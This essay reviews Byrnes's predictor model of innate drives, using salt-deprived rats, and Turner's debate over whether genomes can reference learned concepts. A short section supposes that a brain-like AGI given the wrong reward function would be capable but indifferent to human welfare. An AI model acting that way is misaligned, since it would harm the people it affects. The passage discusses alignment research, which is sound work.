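The group's experiments with live chicks also suggest that some of a chick's expectations are not easily changed by experience. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), chicks continued to treat hidden objects as still existing even though what they had seen contradicted this. In a conference talk, Samantha Wood (2026), another member of the group, attributes the abilities of newborn animals to general-purpose networks in bodies with a specialised structure. An animal's body does affect what it sees, for instance through the height of its eyes or the way its head moves. It is less clear how a body could make a chick run towards a stuffed hen, and not towards the same feathers in pieces, in its first five minutes of sight.

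## Steven Byrnes's account: learned predictors with innate targets

A newly hatched chick can start with a rough inherited preference and learn the details. The rat at the salt lever is harder to explain because its learning came first. By the time it ran short of sodium, its brain had already recorded what the lever predicts, in nerve cells that no genome could have picked out in advance. That record then had to reach the inherited circuits that respond to a lack of sodium. Steven Byrnes, a physicist before he turned to AI safety, has proposed how it gets there in a series of blog posts. He thinks the brain learns to predict a fixed list of inherited signals, such as the taste of salt, and that inherited circuits then react to the prediction much as they would to the salt itself.

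### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether a part must learn before it is useful. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum at first send signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through experience. He counts the hippocampus as part of the cortex and the nucleus accumbens as part of the striatum. He calls these parts, which make up over 90% of the human brain, the Learning Subsystem. Most of the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth.

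Byrnes thinks the genome provides the cortex's layout and learning rule, so the cortex isn't a blank slate. Similarly, a person chooses the layout and learning rule of an artificial neural network, even though its connection strengths may start out random. The animal also doesn't have to learn everything from its surroundings. In a hypothetical example Byrnes gives, a songbird inherits the ability to judge whether a song is good but not the knowledge of how to sing one, which it learns by trial and error.

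The Steering Subsystem consists largely of specific rules. In *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, Byrnes compares them to a rule in tax software that attaches a particular form if a company has an office in Texas. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another makes food rewarding and lowers fertility when an animal is undernourished. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. The genome couldn't attach that escape response to the visual cortex, because the visual cortex learns its own patterns, and the cells that come to represent a dark shape differ from mouse to mouse. Byrnes concludes that each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Signals from the tongue, for example, go both to the cortex and to a taste centre in the brainstem.

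Some of these rules contain a number that experience can change. Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Pereira-Derderian and colleagues, in which a circuit in the rat hypothalamus raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. He regards this as an adjustable setting, quite different from learning in the cortex. Such a setting could explain why a rat's first salt depletion can strengthen its appetite for salt during the next one.

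### From a thought to an action

In Byrnes's account, the cortex builds the world model and uses it to produce thoughts. He uses "thought" loosely, so a rat has one when it notices a lever, remembers a taste or is about to turn left. Other cells, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, form perhaps hundreds of Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal in the Steering Subsystem from the current thought. One might predict the taste of salt, and others salivation or freezing in fear.

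The salt predictor receives connections from many different cells in the cortex. When salt reaches the tongue, the brainstem sends a correction that strengthens the connections from cells that were active just before. If those cells fire again and no salt follows, their connections weaken. The cells that respond to the lever therefore gain influence over the prediction, wherever they are in the cortex.

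The hypothalamus and brainstem receive all these forecasts, along with direct information about the body, such as hormone levels and pain. Their inherited circuits then produce hormones, reflexes and a signal Byrnes calls valence. If valence is positive, the current thought persists and the animal carries out any action it contains. If valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

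One Thought Assessor forecasts valence itself, much as a stored value forecasts reward. Valence often follows this forecast because the inherited circuits have no stronger evidence. In Byrnes's example, a person goes upstairs for a sweater. Nothing warm happens during the half minute on the stairs, so only the forecast keeps the person climbing. When there is stronger evidence, the inherited circuits can override the forecast. The salt lever has led only to disgust, so its valence forecast is negative. But when a rat is low on sodium, that deficit and the forecast of salt together produce a positive valence, and the rat approaches the lever.

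The genome therefore determines what the brain forecasts and what each forecast triggers in each state of the body, while the brain learns from experience which thoughts produce the forecast. Inherited circuits don't need to represent levers, and the cortex doesn't need to represent how valuable salt is to a salt-depleted animal.

### The salt lever in numbers

A small calculation illustrates this, using invented numbers. Suppose the sight of the salt lever produces a salt forecast of 0.9, and the sight of the lever that predicted nothing produces one of 0.05. Let an inherited circuit multiply the forecast by −1 when the rat has enough sodium and by +2 when it is depleted:

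| Lever in view | Salt forecast | Valence with enough sodium | Valence when depleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt lever | 0.9 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Lever that predicted nothing | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.1 |

The forecasts are the same in both states. If the predictor starts at 0 and closes a tenth of the gap to 1 with each squirt, it reaches 0.9 after 22 pairings. It learns equally fast whether the rat loves or hates the squirts, because its training signal is the taste, not the pleasure. In the test, the lever appears without salt, so the forecast drops to 0.81 after one presentation, but the depleted rat's valence is still about +1.6.

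The table leaves out the bad valence forecast. Byrnes suspects that the brain usually blends the forecast with the inherited circuits' result instead of switching completely between them. If the valence forecast for the salt lever were −0.9, an equal blend with +1.8 would give +0.45, and the rat would still approach, though less eagerly.

The multiplication is almost the same as in *Reward Bases*, which also keeps a learned estimate of salt separate from salt's current value. But *Reward Bases* attaches its estimates to situations, while a Thought Assessor takes thoughts as input, so a memory of the lever or a plan to visit it could also produce some forecast of salt. Byrnes also says where the brain does the multiplication, and he puts an important limit on how far ahead the salt forecast can reach.

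### Three ways to detect a thought of salt

Byrnes first tried to explain the experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he has since marked as deprecated. He already supposed that an inherited circuit rewards the cortex for thinking of salt when the body lacks it. He was less sure how the circuit could detect such thoughts, and he considered three mechanisms.

The simplest proposal starts from the common idea that the cortex constantly predicts its own inputs. The genome could wire the salt signal to a particular spot in the cortex, then wire an output from a cell there that carries the prediction of that signal. Byrnes had found no independent evidence for such an output, and two years later he was more confident that the proposal was wrong.

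Alternatively, the cortex could have an output reserved for salt, and the brainstem could reward it for using that output whenever salt was on the tongue. Having learned to do this with real salt, the cortex might then do it with imagined salt too. Byrnes worried that it would also learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of salt, regardless of what the animal was thinking about. (He later found this objection less convincing, since further training could correct false signals.)

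He favoured a separate module that learns which patterns in the cortex come before the taste of salt, an idea that became the Thought Assessor. In 2020 he placed it mainly in the amygdala. Within two years he preferred a loop that included the insula and the ventral striatum, and he now places predictors of this kind in parts of the amygdala, the septum and the shell of the nucleus accumbens. The idea has changed much less than its proposed location, which suggests that the anatomy was never the main reason for believing it. The shell is a reasonable candidate, because one part of it showed the largest increase in Fos when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever.

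Byrnes first explained the nibbling as part of a foresighted plan to get salt, but nibbling the lever never produced any. He now thinks that a sudden positive valence strengthens whatever the rat is thinking about, and a rat whose lever has just slid out of the wall is probably thinking about the lever. With food, some rats go to the lever and others to the dish, which he attributes to differences in attention. Both kinds of rat approached the salt lever equally, perhaps because the salt came through a tube in the mouth, so there was no dish to visit.

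### Two routes to a new value

The 2020 post couldn't easily explain why thirsty rats don't press more for sugar water until they have drunk it while thirsty. Byrnes addressed that problem in 2024 in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which distinguishes two pathways through which a new need can change behaviour.

In one pathway, the forecasts themselves change. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns to forecast high valence when it feels thirsty and thinks of sugar water. Later it learns that a lever delivers sugar water. When it is next thirsty and thinks of pressing the lever to get some, the forecast is high and the rat presses. Byrnes regards this as essentially Dickinson and Balleine's theory of incentive learning. (Dickinson read an early draft with a somewhat different thesis, and Byrnes thanks him for "devastatingly criticizing" it.)

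In the other pathway, the forecasts stay the same but the Steering Subsystem responds to them differently, as the salt table shows. This pathway works only if a forecast of the relevant bodily event is active when the animal chooses, and Byrnes thinks the untrained thirsty rat has no such forecast when it looks at the lever. Its inherited circuits would make the drink rewarding, and its world model links the lever to the drink, but without the forecast those circuits don't respond when the rat sees the lever.

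Salt is a difficult case for this explanation, because Krieckhaus and Wolf's sodium-depleted rats did press a bar that had once delivered sodium. Like Dickinson, Byrnes thinks that being back in the cage made these rats expect salt and excited them, and that pressing was an obvious outlet for the excitement. His account adds that the expectation came from the cage rather than from pressing because the rats had tasted salt while in the cage, with no delay, but had to walk to the drink after each press.

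The compartment experiments also fit this account, although Byrnes doesn't discuss them. A salt-depleted rat that wandered into the compartment where it had once drunk salt would immediately see the familiar surroundings, so a short-range forecast could keep it there even if it hadn't planned to go in.

### How far ahead a bodily forecast reaches

The explanation depends on Byrnes's claim that forecasts of bodily events fade quickly when time, distraction or further steps separate the thought from the event, while the valence forecast extends much further. A person whose crush is about to walk in may blush and feel their heart race. If the crush has said "get a job first", the same person can still be motivated two months later to spell-check a cover letter, but doing so doesn't make them blush.

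He draws some support from conditioning experiments, in which animals are much worse at learning that a light predicts a shock if the shock comes a few seconds after the light goes off. But poor learning across a gap would weaken the valence forecast too, so these experiments don't show that the two kinds of prediction differ. He also estimates that predicting valence takes up around a fifth of a rodent's extended striatum, and each bodily prediction only a tiny fraction of a percent. A larger predictor could plausibly handle more remote consequences, but its size alone doesn't prove that it does.

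A story Dickinson tells about himself illustrates this account. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, thinking about watermelon before he saw it produced a forecast of good valence, based on years of enjoying it, but hardly any forecast of nausea. Seeing the fruit produced the nausea forecast, and the bad experience of eating it then corrected the valence forecast. Similarly, rats that had been ill kept working for sugar water until they tasted it again.

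In January 2026 Byrnes added a correction. After an experience like Dickinson's, the idea of eating watermelon seems unwise from a distance and also turns the stomach. So, at least in people, a remote plan can trigger a forecast of nausea. He offers two possible reasons. The brain may have several nausea predictors with different sensitivities, and eating the fruit may allow one to train another. Or the first illness may have linked nausea only to signals that real fruit produces, such as smells, and the second tasting may have extended the link to signals that imagination can also produce. He still thinks valence forecasts generally extend to more remote plans than nausea forecasts do.

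That makes the theory harder to test. If some bodily forecasts can extend over a long distance after suitable training, their short range may come from what they have learned rather than how the brain builds them. Byrnes also counts the eight seconds between the salt lever's appearance and the salt as no delay, because the lever looks the same at the start and end of those seconds and the rat can generalise from one moment to the other. Time, distraction, extra steps and similarity all contribute to the distance, so the theory could fit almost any result unless somebody measured them separately.

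Byrnes allows that salt itself might differ from sugar water, or that the rats in the lever experiment might have generalised from mild shortages earlier in life. Even his framework permits several explanations for many of these results, so he would rather learn about the brain by tracing its connections or by stimulating and destroying particular cells.

### Could the rat query its own reward system?

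A planner might not need Thought Assessors if it could run an imagined outcome through the brain's real reward system and see the resulting reward. Byrnes compares this with two game-playing programs. AlphaZero has the rules of its game built in, so it can check whether an imagined game would end in a win. A rat built this way would pass the salt test. MuZero has to learn to predict rewards from those it has already received, so a rat built like MuZero would fail.

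He doubts that a brain could work like AlphaZero. The true reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, on hormones and on calculations by millions of cells, and he can't see how a brain could compute all of that for a hypothetical case. He also sees good evidence that the cortex chooses thoughts and actions using learned predictions of reward, which would be hard to combine with querying the true reward directly.

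This objection is strong against a complete query but weaker against a partial one, because the brain needs to engage only the circuits that handle salt to evaluate an imagined mouthful of it. Dayan and Berridge's simplest explanation involves roughly this kind of partial query, in which the lever activates some of the same sensory areas as the taste. A Thought Assessor similarly amounts to a query limited to a fixed list of bodily signals, and the inherited circuits respond to it according to the body's current state.

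The last limitation affects planning. Byrnes imagines someone who feels sick while ordering a cake for next week. The order seems unappealing, although the person knows they will be well when the cake arrives. They can still place it, because the valence forecast or some other motive can outweigh the nausea. A planner with unrestricted access to the reward system could evaluate the cake according to how the person will feel next week, so the current nausea would not make it reluctant to order.

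Byrnes also disagrees with Dayan and Berridge's description of the rats' response as model-based. He objects that this label groups the learned world model, which predicts events, with an inherited rule that only turns a forecast and a bodily state into a response. The dispute is partly about words, but it affects where an experimenter should look, because the model and the rule could be in different parts of the brain.

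### Richer inheritance

Alternatively, the rat may inherit much more than Byrnes supposes. In the 2020 post, he imagined the psychologist Steven Pinker making this reply, though he admitted that it might be a straw man. On this view, a rat's genome builds one module for food, taste and fullness, another for finding its way and another for objects in space. The brain would then have a place for salt from the start, and it would not be hard to explain how the need for sodium is wired to that place.

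Byrnes accepts that an adult brain may contain something like these modules, but he thinks learning builds them. One of his reasons, which he concedes sounds stupid, is that he can't imagine how newly learned content would connect to an inherited module. The lever experiment can't distinguish between the two views, because on both of them the rat learned what the lever predicts and inherited the value it places on salt.

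Byrnes bases his case for a cortex that learns from scratch on other evidence. The cortex looks broadly similar throughout, yet its regions handle vision, movement and language, as one might expect if similar learning methods had received different inputs. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion small cells called granule cells, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection to them. In fruit flies, the comparable wiring differs between genetically identical animals. If the wiring is random in detail, the cells that receive its output have to learn what that output means. But Byrnes is convinced mostly by how many facts he has managed to explain by assuming the hypothesis, and other people will find that hard to evaluate.

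Many evolutionary psychologists would reject it, as would researchers who think evolution has "pretrained" the cortex. A reader called Jan raised several difficulties in the comments on the post. Species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution share maps with a regular layout in their sensory areas. Cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything because experimenters kept their eyelids shut. Jan asked why evolution would leave every animal to discover edges, which have existed for as long as eyes have, and when a brain counts as "initialised", since it grows and learns at the same time.

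Byrnes notes that the retina produces waves of activity before birth, which could serve as training data. Closed eyelids wouldn't prevent these waves, so Jan's example doesn't refute him. But if early abilities can be explained by learning before birth, it is difficult to name one that would refute him. Lehrman made a similar complaint about people calling behaviour innate because the animal showed it soon after hatching.

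The chick experiments provide a better test, with mixed results. Chicks that had lost the IMM still preferred hens but couldn't learn to recognise a particular hen. Byrnes would expect this, because the IMM belongs to the part of the bird brain that he groups with the cortex. But the nucleus taeniae, which may contribute to the preference, is comparable to part of the amygdala, which he places in the Learning Subsystem. If the nucleus taeniae distinguishes hens from scrambled hens before a chick has seen either, then either it receives that information from the Steering Subsystem or Byrnes has drawn the boundary between the two subsystems in the wrong place.

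The explanation of the salt lever requires only that the genome can't specify which cells will represent this particular lever, which is hard to dispute. That is a much weaker claim than the full hypothesis, and the explanation would still hold if the visual cortex had built-in edge detectors. Jan also came to accept that a program that learned from scratch might reach a state much like the brain's.

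### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Varying the gap between the lever and the salt would test Byrnes's most distinctive claim. One group of rats would receive the salt as the lever withdrew, as in the original experiment, and another would receive it 15 seconds later, with a distraction in between. The experimenter would train both groups until they avoided the lever equally, then deplete their sodium for the first time. On Byrnes's account, the first group should approach the lever and the second should keep avoiding it, because only the valence forecast spans a gap that long. If the rats instead planned using an inherited value for salt, both groups should approach the lever, provided they still remembered what it led to.

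Recordings could test the separation between forecasts and responses. Some cells in the amygdala, septum or accumbens shell should respond to the salt cue equally before and after depletion, as the forecasts in the table do. Further along, the response should change with the need. Tindell's cells in the ventral pallidum behaved like this later stage, but nobody has identified the earlier one. Silencing the earlier-stage cells should stop a depleted rat from approaching the salt lever without affecting its response to the sugar lever. A rat with enough sodium should still avoid the salt lever, because its valence forecast would be intact.

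The account also requires learned forecasts to reach the circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sense the body's needs. Recordings have shown this for food but not yet for salt.

### A slot for the reward function

Byrnes studies rats because he expects somebody eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns in a brain-like way. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that the source code of such a system would have a slot for a reward function, which would serve the role of the hypothalamus and brainstem in an animal. The programmers could put any reward function there, and the wrong one would produce a capable system that was indifferent to human welfare. He considers finding the right one an open problem.

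Programmers of an AI that learned from scratch would face a difficulty similar to the genome's, because the AI would store its knowledge in a vast, unlabelled structure. If they wanted it to cure Alzheimer's disease, they couldn't write code that pointed to its concept of the disease, because they wouldn't know where in the structure that concept was, or whether it had formed yet. Evolution avoided this problem for salt by training a predictor on the taste. In 2020 Byrnes suggested that engineers might do something similar, though he wasn't sure that anyone should, with a module that learned to recognise certain subjects in an AI's internal activity and rewarded the AI for thinking about them.

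Byrnes doesn't expect intelligence to produce good motives by itself. Some drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for a system to become intelligent. But high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and other people well while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts, so he concludes that intelligence doesn't require those instincts. A programmer could leave them out and install a drive to increase a company's bank balance instead. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to find out how the human Steering Subsystem produces compassion and guilt, so that developers could include something similar.

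Today's language models mostly follow instructions sensibly, but this doesn't reassure Byrnes. He attributes it to the models having learned chiefly by imitating what people write, and he thinks it wouldn't carry over to a system that learned chiefly by pursuing reward. How much his argument matters therefore depends on which kind of system developers build.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone states explicitly in an essay for Asterisk that Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. He is nonetheless enthusiastic about the model, and in 2016 had himself proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have neglected the question of what a system should be trained to do.

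Byrnes also cites evidence from animals other than rats. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where he would expect evolution to have put its specific rules. This is only weak support, because those regions also control breathing, heartbeat and many other functions that need specialised cells. The fruit fly is better evidence. Its roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neurons send signals to separate compartments of a learning centre, an arrangement that would suit many predictors with different targets. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how well a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, so a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned, as Byrnes's account requires.

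Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No inherited circuit contains the concept of a scientist. If Byrnes is right, a predictor has learned over the years which thoughts tend to precede some simpler inherited reaction, and it now responds to thoughts about colleagues. The reaction to salt is easy to identify because the tongue supplies it, but nobody yet knows which signals train the predictors for shame or friendliness. Marblestone thinks finding out would take large brain-mapping projects and years of work, and he warns that even a complete answer might not show how to steer an AI far more intelligent than people.

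## Whether a genome can refer to learned concepts

No sense organ detects that a relative is in trouble or that a colleague has lost respect for someone, the way taste cells detect salt. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution had no direct way to give people motives about such things. He built on Byrnes's work, though Byrnes and others then disagreed with parts of the argument.

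### Turner's argument

Turner starts with the difficulty that Byrnes illustrates with Alzheimer's disease. Before training an AI, engineers who want it to value trees can't write a program that reads how many trees the AI believes there are, because nobody yet knows which parts of the network will represent trees.

He thinks the genome is in the same position with the human brain:

1. The cortex probably starts with random connections and learns its concepts from experience.
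2. The cells that come to represent a concept therefore differ from person to person. Even the broad area that handles language varies.
3. To make people afraid of death by wiring alone, the genome would have to connect the cells that represent death to a circuit for fear.
4. It can't, because nothing has yet determined which cells those will be.

The same goes, in his view, for thoughts about one's family, about seeking power, about being cheated or about another person's status.

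Unlike learned concepts, the output cells of the retina are in a predictable place, so a genome could connect them to a detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. Turner doesn't object to innate mechanisms of this kind. He also accepts that genes shape adult ideas indirectly, as an engineer shapes a network by choosing how to train it. But he denies that genes can build a circuit that responds when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. His argument requires only that the locations of such concepts be unpredictable, not that the cortex be random, so finding some built-in structure in the cortex wouldn't be enough to refute it.

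Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- Engineers can solve the problem of finding learned concepts in an AI, and the genome has solved it in people.
- The genome has solved it, but in a way that engineers can't copy.
- The genome can't directly address most of the mental events that interest us.

He favours the last option. If he is right, no gene specifies the idea of a family, yet people reliably come to love their families, and whatever indirect process causes this might work for AI too. But the options don't exclude one another, since the first could be true of salt and the last of most abstract ideas.

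### People born blind

Learned concepts might form in predictable places in the brain. Signals from the eyes enter everyone's cortex at about the same spot, so perhaps cells that detect edges form there, cells that detect shapes a little further on, and the concept of a person at a predictable distance beyond those. The genome could then specify connections to that location.

Turner answers that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so their idea of a person probably forms somewhere else. A circuit aimed at the usual place would miss it, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was meant to produce. Since they do care about other people, Turner infers that the circuit either does little or doesn't exist.

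This argument isn't decisive, although Turner considers it so. One reader objected that changes in the brain's layout needn't move this particular concept. A region that normally represents people by sight might come to represent them by voice and touch. Evolution might also have provided more than one mechanism for something as important as concern for others. Turner acknowledges that the argument applies only to a circuit that checks a fixed place.

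He put the chance that evolution had found another way to detect thoughts about people at under 4%. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he raised his estimate to 8%, though the new figure was for the claim that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the word "innate". That seems a weak reason, because Lehrman's doubts about how pecking develops have little bearing on whether genes could find a concept in the cortex.

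In October 2024 Turner raised the estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a technique for training artificial networks in which the trainer controls which part of the network changes in response to which data, so that knowledge of a chosen subject collects in a chosen part. If a patch of cortex learned mainly while a face was in view, the genome could roughly specify where the resulting knowledge would be. Turner says it isn't clear that brains do anything like this. The estimate rose tenfold because of one engineering result, so it can't have been based on much evidence about brains.

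### Finding a concept by what it goes with

Byrnes accepts that the genome can't list the cells that will encode a learned concept. He once granted that the idea of death might sit within the same millimetre of cortex in most people, but not in the same individual cells. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in March 2025), he calls this the symbol grounding problem. His example is an acquaintance, Rita, who says something about politics that implies he is stupid. Understanding the insult takes learned concepts of Rita, politics and grammar, yet that understanding has to trigger an innate desire to be liked. He adds that saying the brain will learn the connection doesn't help unless one can also explain how the brain gets feedback on whether the connection is right.

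For salt, the taste marks the relevant examples, so a Thought Assessor doesn't need the location of the cells that represent the lever. Another reader suggested that a genome could in effect store a few pictures of trees and, once the brain had matured, select the cell that responded to them most. Byrnes's Thought Assessor does something similar without stored pictures, because the examples come from experience and an inherited signal marks them.

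Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, calls his version proxy matching. A simple innate detector responds to roughly the right things early in life, when little else in the animal's surroundings would trigger it. A learned circuit that responds at the same times becomes linked to the detector and gradually takes over its function. The detector can be much cruder than the learned concept, as in imprinting. Cannell expects such a system to fail when early life is unusual or when something else resembles the target, and he sees such failures in people who get angry at inanimate objects or are attracted to pictures.

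Byrnes argues that an innate detector can't be part of the system it trains. In a discussion under his post *Is RL involved in sensory processing*, he gives the example of a 12-layer artificial network with random initial connections. Nobody could tell from the tenth layer whether the network's input showed a person, because what each unit there will come to represent isn't fixed in advance. For the same reason, he argues, the cortex can't contain an innate snake detector that triggers a particular reaction. He thinks the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the eyes, contains simple detectors for snakes, faces and approaching birds. The face detector may respond to little more than three dark blobs in an upside-down triangle.

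Researchers disagree about whether the superior colliculus can detect faces by itself. In 2024 Yu, Katz and colleagues temporarily inactivated the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and visual responses in the superior colliculus disappeared. They concluded that its responses to faces depend on the cortex. A reply, *Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input*, argues for other explanations, partly because some people with damage to the visual cortex still respond to things they can't consciously see. If Yu and Katz are right, brains may not detect faces with a detector wired straight to the retina, like the one in Turner's example. His general point could still hold, because the first stage of the visual cortex has a regular layout that a genome might rely on. But the boundary between what a genome can refer to and what it can't would then lie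 within the cortex.

Cannell points out that a crude detector also produces unreliable training labels. He imagines using a bad cat detector to label a set of images, 20% of which show cats, and training a program to recognise cats from those labels. Suppose the detector responds to 90% of the cats and 10% of everything else. Among 1,000 images, it would label 180 cats correctly and mislabel 80 other things as cats, so almost a third of the program's examples of cats would be wrong. Cannell proposes combining the labels with what the cortex has already learned about how images vary. Most of the real cats resemble one another and the mistakes are more scattered, so the program could learn to reject images unlike most of its examples.

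Turner replied that examples such as imprinting start from things the animal can sense directly, which the genome could always access. The innate detector does respond to such things, but it trains a predictor that comes to respond to learned patterns. In Byrnes's explanation of the salt experiment, an inherited circuit receives a forecast of salt from cells that represent a particular lever, and no genome could have specified those cells in advance.

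This refutes the title of Turner's essay if "inaccessible" means that inherited circuits can never respond selectively to anything learned. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that genes can't wire up a concept by its location. Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope say they always allowed for roundabout influences, but Ngo complained that what one person calls "roundabout" another might call "directly specifying". The rest of the argument is still useful because it implies that genes can attach a motive to a learned concept only if something they can already detect accompanies that concept often enough.

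### Goals set inside the body

In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit thinks Turner overlooks how much evolution had achieved before there was a cortex. Cells could already build a body of the right shape, and organisms without nerve cells looked for food and avoided danger. When the cortex evolved, older control systems already detected whether the body was hungry or under threat, so the genome only had to pass their results to the cortex as internal sensations.

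Kulveit describes this in terms of active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that the brain predicts its own inputs and acts to make the predictions come true. The genome fixes a prediction, such as not being hungry, and the animal learns whatever keeps it true, including an interest in food. A later review of Turner's essay argues similarly that learned models are tied to the older circuits from the start, because they learn to predict the state of the body, among other things. It cites as evidence that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear.

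Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that the genome has access to abstract ideas in this way. The example of the armed stranger doesn't settle the question, because the thought could activate an old circuit through a learned association between weapons and harm, which Turner never denied. Kulveit's point does make the list of signals a genome can use much longer. For example, hunger isn't a raw sensation and may take a lot of processing to compute, but the cells that compute it are in a predictable place.

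An internal goal, however, can explain the salt experiments only if the genome also links the need for sodium to the taste of salt. If the genome fixed only the prediction that the body has enough sodium, a depleted rat would be driven to do something, but Robinson and Berridge's rats had never experienced salt ending a shortage, so they couldn't have learned that salt would help. Young rats that need water seem to be driven in this way without knowing what would help, since they detect their dehydration but don't look for water.

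### Do heritable values count against Turner?

In October 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to shard theory, a wider theory that Turner and Pope had built on the argument. In this theory, a person's values are many learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, that grew out of a few crude inherited rewards. Miller thinks this leaves far too much to learning. Studies of twins and families find that people's values, like other psychological traits, are partly heritable. Heritability also tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. If genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest, he would expect it to fall. And genes influence the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex.

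Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. It does not show how the genes work. If an inherited sensitivity to some reward and a person's experiences each account for half of the variation in a trait, its heritability is 50%, even though no gene refers to any concept. Conversely, a drive that every member of a species inherits in exactly the same form has a heritability of zero. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

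Byrnes explained the rise with age in a similar way. His example is Alice, who inherits rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her but never hears of any during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. People with similar inherited rewards would therefore grow more alike as they gained more freedom to choose how they live.

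Miller also argued that the genome never has to "scan" a finished organ in order to build it, since otherwise evolution could not have produced a spine or a retina either. But this argument does not carry over to learned concepts. Genes that build better retinas can spread because retinas form in much the same way in every member of a species, whereas which cells will represent Rita depends on whether a person ever meets her.

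His criticism counts more against the idea that people inherit only a few crude rewards than against Turner's argument, which restricts what inherited circuits can refer to, not how many there are or how complicated they can be. Byrnes wouldn't have called the inherited rewards crude. He guesses that describing them would take thousands of lines of code, and that describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

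Another participant in the discussion of Turner's essay suggested a better genetic test: whether a gene can change one value and nothing else. A gene that altered only how people thought about seeking power would be strong evidence of fine control, even if its mechanism were indirect. But showing that the gene had no other effects would be very hard.

### From salt to family

Salt is about the easiest case possible. Almost every mouthful of salt comes with its taste, which keeps correcting the animal's prediction throughout life. What the genome can detect is also very close to what the animal needs. Sodium-deficient rats do treat lithium salts like table salt, but rats in the wild would rarely come across them.

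Kinship cannot be sensed directly in the way a taste can. A reader of Turner's essay proposed that the genome could make babies store the face they see most, or favour people whose smell resembles their own. Cannell suggested that the brain could estimate kinship from how much of its capacity it devotes to modelling a particular person, because people know their relatives best. A rule based on familiarity would count an adoptive mother as family and miss a brother who grew up elsewhere. Cannell believes that people do make such mistakes, because relatives raised apart may lack the usual sexual aversion to each other. Turner accepted that genes could do these things, but doubted that they would be locating the concept of family. His doubt is reasonable, because that concept includes cousins a person has never met.

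Byrnes shows how inherited circuits could still produce different feelings about different people. In his example, a small child inherits a detector for adult humans that triggers fear by default. A stranger frightens the child, and the predictors learn to predict fear. If the stranger stays, is kind and plays, the child relaxes and the predictors learn to predict that instead. At the next meeting they predict safety, and the inherited circuit uses that prediction instead of its default. The child now treats this adult differently from others, without any inherited circuit for family or friends.

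To explain why people care what happens to others, rather than just feel relaxed around them, Byrnes relies on what he calls transient empathetic simulation. A person learns to flinch at the thought "my stomach is getting punched", and the thought "his stomach is getting punched" involves some of the same cells, so it produces a weaker flinch. Inherited circuits could respond to that faint signal by, for example, making another person's happiness unpleasant, as in envy, or another person's pain distressing.

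The circuits would have to distinguish this signal from a memory of one's own injury and identify whose pain it was. Byrnes suggests that they use other information, such as whether a human is in view and how much one likes that person. But people also worry about relatives hundreds of miles away. He says he is skipping over problems he thinks are solvable. His latest attempt, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he still describes as a sketch, combines visual detectors in the superior colliculus and learning in the amygdala with brainstem signals that direct attention and adjust how fast the brain learns.

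Another difficulty is that relatives change. In Byrnes's account of imprinting, a gosling's predictor stops learning after a few hours, so other geese can't retrain it. A parent's predictor has to keep learning, because a baby soon looks and sounds quite different. But if a crude detector for babies kept training it, the predictor would come to respond to other people's babies too. Salt doesn't pose this problem, because an animal that needs salt doesn't have to tell one piece from another.

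The predictor account works in principle for salt, but it still has to be worked out for family, since nobody has identified the signals that would train the predictors or shown that they pick out the right people.

### How much information fits in a genome

Turner's argument concerns where concepts are, but the size of the genome sets a separate limit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew attention to it in 2019. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a paper on which Zador also worked, give these approximate figures:

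| | Worm (*C. elegans*) | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the genome | 200 million bits | 1 billion bits |
| Neurons | 302 | 10 billion in the cortex |
| Information needed to list the connections | 90,000 bits | at least 1,000 trillion bits |

The worm's genome could list every connection in its brain more than 2,000 times. The human genome is up to a million times too small to list the connections in the cortex alone, and it must also hold the instructions for building the rest of the body. Even if it encoded only the cortex, it would have a tenth of a bit for each cortical neuron. The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing connections rather than a list of them.

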